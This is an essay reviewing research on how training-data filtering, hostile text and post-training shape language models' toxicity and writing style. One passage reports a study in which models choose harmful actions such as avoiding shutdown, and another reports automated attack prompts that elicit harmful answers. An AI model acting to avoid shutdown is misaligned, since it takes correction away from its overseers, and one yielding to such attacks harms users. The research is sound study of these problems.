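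The punctuation rule would delete the careless reply about the high street because it doesn't end with a full stop. The hostile reply is perfectly punctuated and contains no listed words, so it would survive both steps, provided the page was long enough. A filter intended to remove offensive and broken text can therefore delete a harmless reply for being badly typed while keeping an offensive one.

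The blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the remaining tokens, so the pages it removed were on average roughly three times as long as those it kept, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

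They also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets from known locations. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the finished C4, African American English made up 0.07% of pages and White-aligned English 97.8%.

These figures imply that African American English was only about 0.11% of pages even before the blocklist. The blocklist made the shortage worse, but most of it must have had other causes. The other filters may be responsible, or people may seldom write the dialect on public web pages. The dialect model may also have missed much of it because it was trained on tweets.

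Just over half of C4's pages came from servers in the United States. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. These figures probably understate how much people in India and Nigeria wrote, because many sites use servers abroad. Google's patent archive, which includes machine translations of foreign patents, supplied more tokens than any other website.

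OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 instead scored whole documents by their resemblance to text the developers considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter as a classifier that distinguishes Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

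Among opinion pieces, articles with "I" or "you" in them scored 5 percentage points lower than comparable articles without, and doubling the length of an article raised its score by 9 points. Subject mattered more, with articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than articles about food. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated places also got higher scores, but each factor had a small effect. Schools in areas with house prices twice as high scored one point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

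The filter was poor at recognising quality in any ordinary sense. News from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones, and poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction. Text containing "I" and "you" also scored lower, which is the most relevant finding for style. If this also holds outside school newspapers, the filter works against letters, forum replies and dialogue, which use both words often.

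Newer filters select different text from older ones, and from one another. *Organize the Web* (2025) compared the contents of a web collection before and after two widely used quality filters. News articles fell from 9.0% of the collection to 6.7% under FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational text, and to 3.9% under DCLM-fasttext. Entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6% under FineWeb-Edu but rose slightly to 8.8% under DCLM-fasttext.

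The same paper gives mixtures of topics tuned for particular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Sport fell from 7.3% to 0.1% in the mixture for a benchmark of exam questions and rose to 12.3% in the one for a benchmark of sentence completion. "High-quality text" thus largely means text that helps with the test the developer has chosen. *Blu-WERP* (2025), which describes another filtering system, lists question-and-answer forums with spam and legal notices among the formats nearly absent from the filtered text, and treats their absence as a sign that the system works.

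### What hardly appears

Some language is missing from training text even before filtering because it was never collected. People speak far more than they write, yet transcribed speech makes up only about 1% of the English tokens that Myntti and colleagues counted, and interviews and speeches are more formal than everyday conversation. Web crawlers can't collect most text messages, personal letters or email, and an audit of web pages can't estimate how much of this private writing exists. The collection that Myntti and colleagues drew on covers only 193 of the several thousand languages people speak.

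Some developers add informal text on purpose. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines the leaning towards American English in six collections of training text. One of them, Dolma, includes forums and social media as well as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. But the forum and social media posts are public, and people write differently when strangers can read them.

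A training collection includes only part of human writing, and writing records only part of human language. A base model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still write a family argument that sounds like a radio interview.

### How much of it is hostile

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It used Perspective, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, which Perspective defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. About 4.3% of the documents scored at least 0.5, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of GPT-2's training text.

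These shares are six years old, and both collections consist of pages that Reddit users linked to, so they are a poor guide to what current models are trained on. The classifier also relies heavily on offensive words. It gives too many high scores to African American English, and it could easily miss sarcasm such as "Somebody call the Nobel committee".

The measurements allow a rough test of the claim that models reproduce the proportions in their training text. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write snippets of up to 20 tokens without a prompt. In a batch of 25 snippets, the chance that at least one was toxic was 33%, which works out at about 1.6% per snippet. A snippet is much shorter than a document and has less room for an insult, so one would expect a figure somewhat below the 4.3% for documents, and 1.6% is at least of the right order of magnitude.

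Toxic prompts raised the rate of toxic output, as the theory predicts. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the open collection, cut each in half and had several models continue the first half 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-3 were almost the same. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or "full of", which an insult can follow fairly naturally.

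They also tried to make GPT-2 more polite. Training it further on a small set of non-toxic documents lowered the two figures to 59% and 23%. Blocking every word on the list of obscenities and slurs that the makers of C4 had used lowered them only to 81% and 43%. Swearing apparently accounts for little of the hostility, even though the classifier used to measure it is especially sensitive to swearing.

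### Training on chosen registers

To find out what a model learns from each kind of text, which audits can't show, researchers train models from scratch on different texts and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Myntti and colleagues trained one model on each register and another on a random sample of the whole collection. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards, and was trained on 100 billion tokens, with some text repeated for the rarest registers. The researchers compared the models on nine benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

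The random sample beat all nine main registers. Only one narrower category, pages that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and information, did better. Descriptions of things and people, instructions, and opinion writing came next. Forum discussion, speech and news did noticeably worse, and advertising, machine translation and lyrics did worst. The result for news is surprising because developers had long used newspapers as an example of good text. Myntti and colleagues point out that it also conflicts with a study of Norwegian models by de la Rosa and colleagues.

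Mixtures did better than any single register. A model trained on equal parts instructions, description, pages that combined the two, and opinion beat one trained on FineWeb. Without the opinion writing, the result was much worse. Adding narrative text made little difference, but adding forum discussion and then speech lowered the scores considerably. The scores may have fallen because the models saw less of the text that helped, rather than because forums or speech do harm. Each addition reduced the share of every other register, from a quarter in the four-part mixture to a seventh in the largest one.

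None of these benchmarks measures style. A model trained on songs might write good lyrics and still fail a science test, and Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their tests put it at a disadvantage. A better test of style would be to have the forum model write a recipe and the recipe model write a forum reply.

The experiment shows how selecting training text for knowledge could accidentally narrow its range of styles. FineWeb's developers chose their filters by training small models and comparing their scores on these same benchmarks. A developer who used the results of Myntti and colleagues in that way would cut forum discussion and speech, which contain much of the informal language.

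### Adding 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added hostile text to see whether a model that had learned from more abuse would be easier to make polite afterwards. Their argument concerns how a model stores what it learns. A model has to represent more features than its internal space has dimensions, so the activation directions for toxicity and other features can't all be at right angles, and some of them must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

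$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1. If the entanglement is 0, one can change feature i without affecting any other. If toxicity's entanglement is close to 1, its direction nearly coincides with that of another feature, perhaps medical vocabulary or slang, so pushing the model away from toxicity will also damage its use of that feature.

For N features in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the highest entanglement of any feature is at least

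$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Some crowding is therefore unavoidable, but one feature can have a direction almost to itself while others are packed closer together. To see whether the amount of data affects which features get more room, Li and colleagues trained tiny networks with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources. The sources had twelve features in total, for which the formula gives 0.43. When one source supplied very little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share increased, their entanglement fell to about the level of the rest.

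By analogy, a model that has seen little abuse should have a muddled representation of it. Li and colleagues tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points.

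More 4chan text in the training data made the untreated models more toxic, at least up to a 20% share. It also made them better at detecting toxicity internally. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only the internal values of individual attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the one with none. This difference is small, but the number of heads with very accurate classifiers also increased, and steering depends on those heads.

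Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal values while it writes. Here the vector points away from toxicity. Steered output was least toxic when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. The next table compares the model trained on that mix with the one trained on C4 alone. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, which consists of statements about minorities, and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, where higher means worse prediction.

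| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
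| Instruction tuning | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The lowest scores are less impressive than they look, because the strongly steered 4chan model's text would be polite but probably not very good. Strong steering raises its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the geometric mean of the probability it gives to the correct next token falls by almost half.

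A fairer comparison uses treatments that do similar damage, as measured by loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering. It is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8 compared with 20) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14 compared with 13). The result for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, is more convincing. It lowered the 4chan model's RTP score to 13 and the C4 model's only to 30, at nearly the same loss. This result is also closer to ordinary practice, because developers use this kind of training much more than steering.

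Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the C4 model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%.

This experiment's results may not generalise. The models were trained on at most about 26 billion tokens, while the larger training sets for current models contain trillions. A bigger model has more dimensions and might form a clear direction for toxicity from a much smaller share of hostile text. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right amount of such text by experiment. They measured entanglement only in the tiny networks, so extending that finding to Olmo-1B depends on the classifiers' accuracy.

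4chan also differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are informal and full of slang, and C4's punctuation rule would delete many of their lines. Some of the benefit might come from adding any forum writing to a collection that had little of it. Training a model with the same amount of good-natured forum chat instead of 4chan would help separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of forum writing in general.

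The C4 model in the first row of the table was trained on text cleaned with a blocklist, yet its continuations still had average toxicity scores of 41 and 31. Cleaning the training text made hostility less common in the output but did not remove the model's ability to produce it.

### Descriptions of a character

Training text can also affect a persona by describing it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues examined whether what people write about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it is told in a prompt that it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage. Each test question describes a situation and offers a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown.

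The model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, the rate fell to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised the rate to 51%. The same amount of text about well-behaved systems lowered it to 9%.

With two options, random guessing would give about 50%, so the unfiltered model and the one with the bad examples both had almost no preference. The 9% is far below chance. Tice and colleagues had written the added documents around the situations in the test questions, which might explain the low rate, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions for which they wrote no documents. The bad examples made no difference on that second set.

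Post-training reduced the gap but did not close it. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples did somewhat better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned more about bad behaviour during pretraining, which made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Li and colleagues argue much the same for toxicity.

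The timing of the good examples mattered as well as their quantity. Most of the benefit remained when they appeared only in an extra stage at the end of base training, with a tenth as much synthetic text or less. The mix of styles in a base model may therefore depend on what it was trained on last, an effect that the simple theory of a perfect predictor leaves out.

Tice and colleagues measured which actions models chose, not their writing style, and they could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Still, if about 1% of the training text can change what a model does as an assistant, descriptions of how assistants talk, such as those of the many stiff, humourless robots in old science fiction, might also change its tone.

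### Whether to filter hostile text

The case for filtering is strongest when people use a base model without further treatment. Adding 4chan text made the untreated Olmo models more toxic. Anyone who can download a model can also run it without steering, so a developer who relies on later treatment needs users to leave it in place. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on clean text did not fully undo what GPT-2 had learned.

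Tice and colleagues cite work in which filtering successfully left models ignorant of particular technical topics. Hostility is probably harder to filter out, because a dangerous technical procedure is likely to appear on relatively few pages and use distinctive terms, whereas people write rudely about all kinds of subjects, often in ordinary words. A filter thorough enough to remove hostility would also remove a large part of everyday argument.

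Keeping hostile text in the training data helps a model recognise abuse, and the experiments suggest that it also makes the model easier to make polite in post-training. Li and colleagues also cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering for toxicity made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions on most subjects. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum or write a convincing villain has a further reason to keep some hostile text.

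Another option is to keep the text and label it. Prabhumoye and colleagues labeled training text as toxic or non-toxic, then began each prompt with the non-toxic label. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, this reduced the toxicity score of a model trained on C4 from 41 to 19 on ToxiGen but only from 31 to 30 on RTP. The label is only one cue in the prompt, so a sufficiently hostile opening can outweigh it.

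The evidence moderately favours keeping some hostile text in an assistant's training data, but it comes from small models, and the best amount for a large model is unknown. Removing the worst text makes sense for a base model that people will use without further training. In either case, a word list is a bad filter because it removes medical advice and much of the available African American English but keeps contempt expressed in formal prose.

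## Comparisons of matched human and machine text

Researchers compare matched human and machine texts to measure how closely a model's writing resembles its training text, because even complete knowledge of the training text would not be enough to tell. They usually cut a human text in two, give the model the opening, and compare its continuation with what the person wrote next.

Suppose a model is given the first 500 words of a 1,000-word blog post about moving house and writes another 500. The model's continuation and the blogger's follow the same opening, so they should share its register and, roughly, its subject. They can still differ by chance, for instance if the blogger recounts a conversation while the model describes the kitchen. Over thousands of texts, these chance differences mostly cancel out, leaving the systematic differences between human and model writing.

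A prompt that gives only a title is a weaker test than one that gives a 500-word opening, because the model has to guess which style the researchers want. The opening contains many cues, so by the Bayesian argument a good predictor should have identified the author's style by the end of it. If the continuation still doesn't match that style, the problem is probably fidelity.

### Participial clauses and abstract nouns

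*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) applied this design to 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts. Six models each continued the opening of a text for about 500 words: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers told the instruction-tuned models to continue "in the same style, tone, and diction" and gave the base models only the opening.

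The researchers then counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary per 1,000 words, using the linguist Douglas Biber's list. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about wrestling: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The instruction-tuned models also used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "robustness") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who acted about half as often as people did. On all these features, the Llama base models were closer to the human rates.

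Vocabulary differed even more. Both versions of GPT-4o used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did, and some obscenities less than a hundredth as often. Models from different companies also differed from each other. The GPT-4o models seldom joined clauses with "and", while all the Llama models did so more often than people. Words like "barely" and "nearly" were more common in GPT-4o's text than in human text, and less common in Llama's. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

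Machine text that is closer to human writing can still be told apart from it. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on the 66 rates to identify which of seven sources, the six models or a person, had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the machine texts as human. Base models produced a third of the machine texts, so even if all the texts misclassified as human came from base models, they would make up fewer than 13% of base-model texts.

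The comparison may also make the instruction-tuned models look better than they are. The researchers dropped every text for which any of the six models refused or gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290 of 12,000. In a second collection, which they built from an existing corpus of American English with 1,500 texts per register, 1,221 academic texts remained but only 1,006 film and television scripts. Some of the losses may be due to base models writing nonsense. But if refusals were concentrated in texts with swearing or violence, the researchers dropped some of the texts that are hardest for an assistant to continue.

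### Biber's dimensions

Sixty-six separate rates are hard to interpret together. Biber's multidimensional analysis, published in 1988, combines such rates into a few scales. It uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups features whose rates rise and fall together. For example, texts with many past-tense verbs also tend to have many third-person pronouns, because stories use both often. Biber called each group a dimension and named it after what its features seem to do in a text. His analysis of English produced six dimensions from 67 features.

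To place a text t on a dimension, one first converts each feature's rate into a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the original corpus, written z. One then adds the values for the features at the positive end and subtracts those for the features at the negative end:

$$D(t)=\sum_{f\in F^{+}} z_f(t)-\sum_{f\in F^{-}} z_f(t)$$

Dimension 2 measures how narrative a text is. In an invented example, past-tense verbs average 40 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 25, and third-person pronouns average 30 with a standard deviation of 20. A crime story with 90 past-tense verbs and 60 third-person pronouns per 1,000 words scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 on these two features. A contract with 5 of each scores −1.4 − 1.25 = −2.65.

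Dimension 1 runs from "involved" to "informational". Involved text has many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, and verbs such as "think" and "believe", as in "I think those shops would've shut anyway, you just didn't notice before". Informational text has more nouns and longer words, as in "The closures probably reflect a wider decline in retail". The two sentences make nearly the same point, so a model could reproduce a human text's argument exactly and still score at the opposite end of the dimension from that text.

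None of the six dimensions measures rudeness or counts typing errors, so the method can miss important differences in hostile and careless writing. If a model continued the careless forum reply with the same loose grammar but perfect spelling, its scores would hardly change.

### A benchmark of stylistic shift

Milička and colleagues built their benchmark on these dimensions. For English they used BE21, a varied corpus of contemporary British writing, and for Czech they used Koditex without its poetry, speech and translations. They gave each of the 16 models the first 500 words of a text. In the system prompt for instruction-tuned models, they asked for at least five thousand words and said the text didn't need to be factually correct. According to the Czech National Corpus's notes on the corpus, the researchers also deleted phrases such as "I'd be happy to continue", so the scores don't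 reflect the most obvious sign of an assistant.

The score starts from the difference between the human continuation and the model's on each dimension d, averaged over all the texts. The researchers divide this average by a standard error that reflects how much the two parts of the same human text differ. They then combine the dimensions as the length of a vector:

$$b_d=\frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}_d},\qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_d b_d^{2}}$$

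If a model's texts are on average 3 points too informational and the standard error is 0.2, then b for that dimension is 15. If b is 8 on another dimension and zero on the rest, B is 17.

A standard error describes the uncertainty of an average, so it shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 900 texts it would be a thirtieth of the standard deviation, and a b of 15 would be a shift of half a standard deviation, which a reader of a single continuation might not notice. A B of 17 therefore doesn't mean that the model's text differs from human text 17 times as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other.

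The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had the best English score. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. On Dimension 1, the second parts of those texts were 1.5 points more informational than the first. The old base model davinci-002 also did well, particularly on Dimension 3, where most other models did badly. Dimension 3 separates text that relies on its situation, with words like "here" and "yesterday", from text that spells out what it refers to.

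Most models shifted text towards informational and explicit writing. This agrees with Reinhart and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models overused nominalisations and phrases joined by "and", both of which Biber counted as signs of explicit reference. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly found about half as many pronouns in essays written with language models as in essays people wrote on their own. On average, the models had little difficulty with narrative style.

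Average shifts can hide large differences between texts, though. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo in text-completion mode with the chat version, the texts that shifted on the first two dimensions were mainly fiction, while press and academic texts changed little. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which all received nearly the same scores regardless of their openings. A user would find that the model usually copes with the sample but occasionally ignores it altogether. Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. A model that made half its texts too narrative and the other half not narrative enough could have an average shift of zero. The Llama base model's good result therefore shows that its averages are right, but is weaker evidence that each continuation suits its opening.

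In one of the paper's sample texts, a memoirist explains that she used to say "Hope so!" as a kind of advance apology. The Llama base model continues in her plain, slightly rambling voice. GPT-4.5 keeps the subject and the confessional tone but exaggerates them, as imitations often do, with "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and a string of further adjectives.

Changing the system prompt shifted the style of all types of text by a similar, large amount. The researchers ran GPT-3.5-turbo once with a short instruction to continue the text and once with the long, leaked prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT in November 2023. With the long prompt, the model's profile was closer to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own profile with the short prompt. The long prompt contained no request to continue the text, so the researchers put that request after each text, and its new position may account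 for some of the shift. Temperature may have shown no such effect because it mainly changes how much individual continuations vary, and the score is an average.

Czech results were much worse. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, about as bad as the worst English scores, and some models missed the human style on all eight dimensions of the Czech analysis. The Czech and English scales are not quite the same. If a model has the same b on every dimension, eight dimensions give a B about 15% larger than six do, and a corpus with more texts has smaller standard errors. I would not read much into the exact ratio between the languages, but the gap is probably too large to come only from these differences in scale.

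Llama and davinci-002 produced no usable Czech, so the base models that did best in English are missing from the comparison. The only model in text-completion mode was GPT-3.5-turbo, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Someone who wants natural Czech therefore can't switch to a base model, the remedy that works best in English.

### What detectors respond to

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions more directly. Both versions continued the same human-written openings from scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation, because instruction-tuned models often write more and length alone can affect a measurement.

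They ran the continuations through several AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the instruction-tuned outputs and 9.2% of the base outputs. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT, the only detector that did not follow this pattern, also had a high rate of false alarms on human text.

Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier that identified at least 87% of base-model texts as machine-written, probably because it was trained on base-model text. Commercial detectors are presumably trained mostly on the output of chat assistants, since that is what their customers want to catch. A low detection rate from these detectors therefore means that base-model texts don't resemble an assistant's, but they could still differ from human writing in other ways. Anand and colleagues also removed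 broken base-model outputs and used another language model to select coherent ones, so the 9.2% detection rate applies only to the better base-model texts.

Their other measure doesn't depend on detectors. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of public text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. Human continuations had the longest matches, followed by base models and then instruction-tuned models. Some of the human texts may be in the collection themselves, which would lengthen their matches, and memorised passages could do the same for the base models. But the order was the same in all five kinds of writing, and it fits the other results.

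Anand and colleagues also found that, in many of the models they tested, part of this assistant-like style lies along a single activation direction.

### Two generations of models, and newer ones

Style can also change between generations of models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared lead paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. It covered an older group of base models from 2023, such as the first LLaMA, and a newer group of instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers parsed every sentence with a hand-built grammar of English that identifies detailed types of constructions and words.

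They measured variety with two indices from ecology, treating constructions like species. The Shannon index is the entropy formula that appears in the loss. The Simpson index is the probability that two randomly chosen constructions are of different types. A writer who used four constructions equally often would have a Shannon index of 1.39 and a Simpson index of 0.75. A writer who used one construction 85% of the time and the other three 5% each would have indices of 0.59 and 0.27.

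Human writing had the most varied syntax in both periods, and the newer models' writing had the least varied. The older base models used an even wider range of word types than people did, while the newer models used a much narrower one. The *Times*'s writing hardly changed between the two periods. Sentence lengths also differed.

| Source | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
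|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Instruction-tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

The newer models' sentences are only moderately longer on average than journalists', but the models wrote almost no short sentences, which make up about a third of the journalists' text by sentence count. The models' long sentences are also simpler than journalists' sentences of similar length. For sentences of 46 to 50 tokens, the parser took 84 seconds on average for the 2025 *Times* and 54 seconds for GPT-4o.

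Gude and colleagues can't attribute these changes to post-training alone. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training text, and they received a different prompt, with instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences. A model that has to fit a story into two or three sentences will tend to make them long.

Differences in factual detail also complicate the comparison. The newer models used fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o seldom quoted anyone. The models had only a headline to work from, while the journalists knew what had happened. A base model readily invents a senator's remarks, so its paragraph looks more like news but is false. Some of the lost fidelity may therefore come from training against invention, which most users would welcome. Presumably for this reason, Milička and colleagues told their models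 that accuracy didn't matter.

None of these studies tests a flagship model released in 2026, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions when a model's developer keeps the base version private. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) made a related comparison between peer reviews by people and reviews by 12 models, the newest of which were GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote their reviews from scratch rather than continuing human text. Human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516. Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews were the closest to human reviews on standard readability formulas but the furthest from them in length.

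Every model in that comparison also had a lower ratio of distinct words to total words than the human reviewers, 0.57 to 0.70 against 0.73. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, even when the vocabulary is equally rich. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 had the lowest ratio and wrote the shortest reviews of any model. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that people use more varied words and phrases than models. These comparisons don't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

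### Does post-training cause the style?

The studies so far suggest that post-training makes instruction-tuned models depart further from human style than base models do. Mahapatra (2026) disagrees in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, which compares four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds no statistically significant difference in how far they depart from human text. The paper concludes that post-training doesn't cause the "AI voice".

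Mahapatra gave each model 15 prompts, such as "Discuss the challenges and opportunities of renewable energy adoption", and collected 1,000 outputs. A program counted 24 features by matching strings of characters, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divided the rate in the output by the rate in a large sample of training text, so a ratio of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the average of these ratios. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions really behaved alike.

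| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs, the average more than doubled after post-training. It seems odd that a thirteenfold increase should not be significant, but there is a simple explanation if the test treats the features as its sample. Suppose that post-training raises one of n features by x and leaves the others alone. The average change and its standard error are then

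$$\bar d=\frac{x}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\left(x^{2}-\frac{x^{2}}{n}\right)}=\frac{x}{n}$$

Their ratio is 1 for any value of x, which gives a p-value of about 0.33 with 24 features. The test therefore cannot detect an effect concentrated in one feature, even one as large as a heading above every sentence.

OLMo comes close to this situation. Its instruction-tuned version used headings about 2,097 times as often as the baseline text, and this one ratio accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average. The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a sample of Dolma, where headings are about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the public collection used as the baseline for the other models. Against the Pile, the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6.

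The Llama 3.1 pair, the only one in which the average fell, has a similar problem. The base model used "delve into" 178 times as often as the baseline text, and that phrase contributes about 60% of the model's average. The Mistral pair isn't properly matched either, because it combines version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned one. I don't think these four pairs support the claim that post-training has no effect.

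The prompts differ from those in the continuation studies, and this probably matters more than the statistics. Anyone who answers "Discuss the challenges and opportunities of renewable energy adoption" is likely to write an essay, and essays contain phrases that are rare in text as a whole. In the Pile, "in conclusion" makes up about 0.0014% of the text. If one human essay in ten used it once in 700 words, its rate would be about ten times that, and human essayists would also seem to have an "AI voice". Mahapatra's ratios therefore mix the effects of register and model, and human answers to the 15 prompts would help to separate them.

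Mahapatra recognises the first effect and calls it context shift. People mostly use models to get explanations, so the models mostly write in the styles that go with explanation. Mahapatra adds that some features sustain themselves, since a text with one heading will probably have another. Both ideas are plausible, especially for lists and headings, though Mahapatra notes that the causal account is untested. Neither explains why a model given 500 words of somebody's memoir continues it with too many abstract nouns. There, the base model and the instruction-tuned one receive the same context, except for the instruction to continue.

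The two studies also measured different features. Mahapatra's list contains none of the grammatical features, such as participial clauses and nominalisations, that most clearly separated the two kinds of model in Reinhart and colleagues' study. It is quite possible that post-training changes a model's grammar a great deal while its use of bullet points depends mostly on the prompt.

Recent base models may also not be a clean control. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so its training text could include pages that ChatGPT wrote, which would explain why a base model uses "delve" so often. Midtraining includes instructions and answers, so a prompt that looks like a request to an assistant might also bring out the assistant's style in a base model, even though the opening of a memoir would not. The oldest model in Mahapatra's data, Pythia-410M, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT. On the same essay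 prompts, its average ratio was 1.13, compared with 2.9 to 12.4 for the newer base models. Pythia is far smaller than most of the others, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But if ChatGPT's text does explain the difference, some of the style in newer base models comes from the post-training of older assistants.

Mahapatra's remaining evidence comes from an attempt to fix the problem in pretraining. The paper describes four versions of a Pythia-sized model, three of them trained with a bonus for spreading their predictions over more tokens. The strongest bonus moved the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.78 and made the output more varied. It also raised perplexity from 48 to 787, which means the model was roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely ones. Much of the variety may therefore just be disorder. The weakest bonus looks like the better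 result, with a ratio of 0.96 and a perplexity of 54. The fact that an intervention in pretraining can change style doesn't show that post-training has no effect on it.

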